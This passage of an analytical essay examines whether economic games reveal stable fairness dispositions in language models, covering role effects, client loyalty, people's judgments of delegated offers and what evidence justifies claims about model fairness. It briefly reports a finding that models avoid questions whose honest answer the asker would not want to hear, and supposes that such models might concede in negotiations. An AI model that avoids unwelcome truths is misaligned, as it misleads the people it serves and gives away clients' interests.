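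In another, they chose which of two questions to answer. The researchers had earlier let models write about anything they liked, then created questions that would lead to similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to every type of question that people had asked. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The size of this effect implies that models would choose such a question over an otherwise similar reference question only about 14 percent of the time.

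Two features of the results support the idea that models have stable dispositions. More capable models made circular choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, less often. Many of the preferences also don't look like things developers intended to teach, since training often rewards models for completing tedious work. But Wang, Lobanova and colleagues cite a study by Yamin and colleagues that found only moderate coherence in models' revealed preferences, so the degree of consistency is still in dispute.

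Having to perform the task makes the choice less hypothetical, but it isn't clear that the model gives anything up by performing it. A person who chooses to sort 160 words instead of 80 gives up time. The researchers avoid this problem by defining a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. That definition is enough for predicting choices, but it doesn't establish that a model would give something up to get what it prefers, which valuing fairness requires.

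The results of this experiment and the one on incentives are compatible, because models can strongly tend to pick certain tasks without working harder when a preferred outcome depends on the result. Neither experiment measured fairness, so both are only indirect evidence about how models split money.

The models' preferences were also very similar, with a median correlation of 0.79 between pairs of models' rankings of question types. If their attitudes to fairness are equally alike, a game could measure a real disposition in each model and still be useless for predicting which will concede most when negotiating.

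The tendency to avoid unwelcome answers might matter more directly. A negotiator has to tell the other side when its offer is too low, and a model that avoids giving bad news might concede instead, which would look like generosity. Nobody has tested whether the models that most often avoid unwelcome answers also concede the most when they negotiate.

### Loyalty to a client

An agent that bargains for someone else may have a duty to favor that person. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, and the buyer's agent knows that the seller's cost is 60. Paying 80 would split the surplus evenly, but if the seller would take 62, the agent would be giving away 18 of the client's money. An agent that pushes the price down to 62 could still believe that even splits are best when nobody owes loyalty to either side. Similarly, people don't usually infer that a lawyer is an unfair person from how hard the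 lawyer bargains for a client.

A formula that Niszczota and Antoniou take from the economics of social norms makes this more precise. It assumes that people dislike falling short of what a norm requires. Applied to a dictator with 10 dollars who gives away g, it becomes

U = (10 − g) − γ × (norm − g)²

as long as the gift is below the norm. The number γ measures how much the person cares about following norms. The best gift is the norm minus 1/(2γ), or zero if that is negative. With a γ of 0.5 and a norm of 5 dollars, the dictator gives 4. If the same person takes on a role in which the norm is only 2 dollars, the gift falls to 1.

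Only this person's role has changed. They have a stable disposition to follow norms, which leads them to split evenly only where the norm calls for it. A model trained on human writing could easily work the same way. To use its gifts in the dictator game to predict how it will negotiate, one would need to know what norm it associates with each role.

Niszczota and Antoniou measured what people consider appropriate when a language model makes the decision. They paid participants for correctly guessing the most common rating of each action, so the results describe what people believe others think. In the British dictator experiment, the even split was the most appropriate choice whether a person or a model divided the money. But on a scale from −1 to 1, a model's offers of 4 and 5 pounds scored 0.21 and 0.20 lower than a person's. Scores for offers of 8 pounds or more did not differ significantly.

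The participants didn't accept acting for someone else as an excuse for a model to give less. Even an equal split scored lower when it came from a model, so part of the effect may be discomfort with delegating the decision at all. The participants were also judging how a windfall was split, with no stated goal, and they might have judged a negotiator with a client differently.

In a second experiment, 1,505 Americans judged refusals in the ultimatum game. They found it about as appropriate for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it. They found it more acceptable for a person to refuse an offer from a model than one from another person, but the difference was clear only for offers of 6 or more out of 10. For low offers, where the researchers had expected the largest effect, the difference was not significant. People therefore seem willing to let an agent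 turn down a bad deal, which is one part of bargaining hard.

Developers are now trying to decide what standard such agents should meet. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) summarizes an October 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic is consulting law firms. According to two people familiar with the talks, the company wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while accepting that the outcome should be reasonable. One idea is for users to sign a document that sets out the agent's task and rules, much like a power of attorney. The company is also considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment.

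A signed mandate would make an agent's conduct easier to judge. If it allowed hard bargaining but prohibited lying, the agent could push for a low price, but not by making false claims about a rival offer. Colliander also reports that Anthropic's researchers compared the rules for agents with those for human intermediaries. American stockbrokers must seek the best available price, and brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate, plus a test of whether they have understood their client.

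Loyalty and concern for the other side don't always conflict. In Anthropic's book exchange, some agents were told to be ruthless, while others also had to see that everyone got a book they liked. Colliander writes that the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while replacing Haiku with Opus improved results six times as much. Readers with different tastes can both gain from a swap, so an agent that considers others may give up less there than when haggling over a single price.

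Researchers could separate the effect of a model's role from its attitude to fairness by giving it the same dispute three times, as the buyer's agent, the seller's agent and a neutral mediator. A model that favors even splits when it has no client should push for its client in the first two cases and propose a price near the middle in the third. If it favored the buyer even as a mediator, loyalty to a client could not explain the result.

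### A stable disposition or a record of one prompt

The best argument for treating games as measurements is that they remove most of what makes negotiations hard to interpret. In a dictator game, the player dividing the money knows how much there is, has no reason to fear the other player and needs no skill at arguing. If two models get the same prompt and one gives half while the other gives nothing, the difference must come from the models. Affonso found a gap almost that large between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano in repeated dilemmas.

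On this view, the game may still have measured something even if its results match negotiation poorly. A fragile glass packed in foam is still fragile, even if it doesn't break when dropped. Similarly, a client's instructions or a wrong belief about the seller's cost could hide a tendency towards even splits. The buyers in the haggling example had fixed preferences but got very different results.

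This defense can explain away any result. Testing it requires predicting in advance how beliefs and roles will change what the model does. Abels and colleagues made predictions of this kind but got the level of generosity wrong.

One argument for treating game results as records of behavior under one prompt is that no prompt is neutral. With an empty system prompt, the model has still been trained to act as an assistant, and the request still resembles an economics experiment. Even the order of two options can greatly change how often a model cooperates. People keep their habits, relationships and reputations when they leave the laboratory, whereas a model starts its next session with a new prompt, which may give it a different character. Every deployed agent is also a model combined with a prompt, so its user most needs to know how it behaves under that prompt.

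But this position doesn't easily explain why differences between models persist across prompts, as they did in the centipede game. Zhou and Ackerman's scores also predicted choices between pairs of outcomes left out of the calculation, which would be impossible if each answer depended only on the details of its own prompt.

The two positions predict different patterns, so experiments can help decide between them. Suppose model A leaves the other side 50 percent when it plays for itself and 30 percent when it plays for a client, while model B leaves 30 and 10 percent. The role matters, but A is 20 points more generous in both roles, which is what a stable disposition would produce. Suppose instead that A leaves 50 and 10 percent, while B leaves 30 percent both times. Their averages are equal, so neither is more generous in general, and any accurate description of their generosity would have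 to mention the role.

A disposition can also be stable within a limited range of situations. A model might reliably favor even splits when it divides a windfall, whatever the wording or currency, but have no such tendency when it buys and sells. Calling this tendency a value would be reasonable as long as the description included its limits.

### Claims that match the evidence

Each wording in this table commits the speaker to more than the one above it and therefore needs more evidence.

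| Wording | Evidence that would justify it |
|---|---|
| "In this prompt, the model offered half." | One recorded answer, with the exact prompt, model version and settings |
| "The model usually offers half in the ultimatum game." | Repeated runs with different wordings, option orders, currencies and stakes |
| "The model gives half even when the other side can't refuse." | A matching dictator game, and evidence that the model understands the rules |
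| "The model favors even splits when it divides money for itself." | Several games, some with unfamiliar payoffs, and no stated goal |
| "The model gives weight to the other side's gain when it negotiates." | Negotiations in which it knows both reservation prices and passes up gains that it could have had, as buyer and as seller |
| "The model values fairness." | The same tendency across roles, including cases where fairness is costly and nothing in the prompt suggests it |
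| "The model is fair." | A defensible standard of fairness for each role, and conduct that meets it both in tests and in ordinary use |

Collecting more answers to one prompt doesn't justify a broader claim about the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always gave half of 200 rupees but only a fifth of 2,000, so "the model gives half in the dictator game" would be false no matter how many times it had given half of the smaller sum.

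The last wording differs from the others because it includes a moral judgment. Two people could agree on everything a model has done and still disagree about whether the model is fair, if one thinks an agent should split every surplus evenly and the other thinks it should get its client the best honest deal.

Unflattering claims need the same care. When told to maximize its own gain, o3 kept most of the surplus in its sales to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker buyer. Calling o3 greedy would require evidence that it also takes most of the surplus when its instructions leave it free to share.
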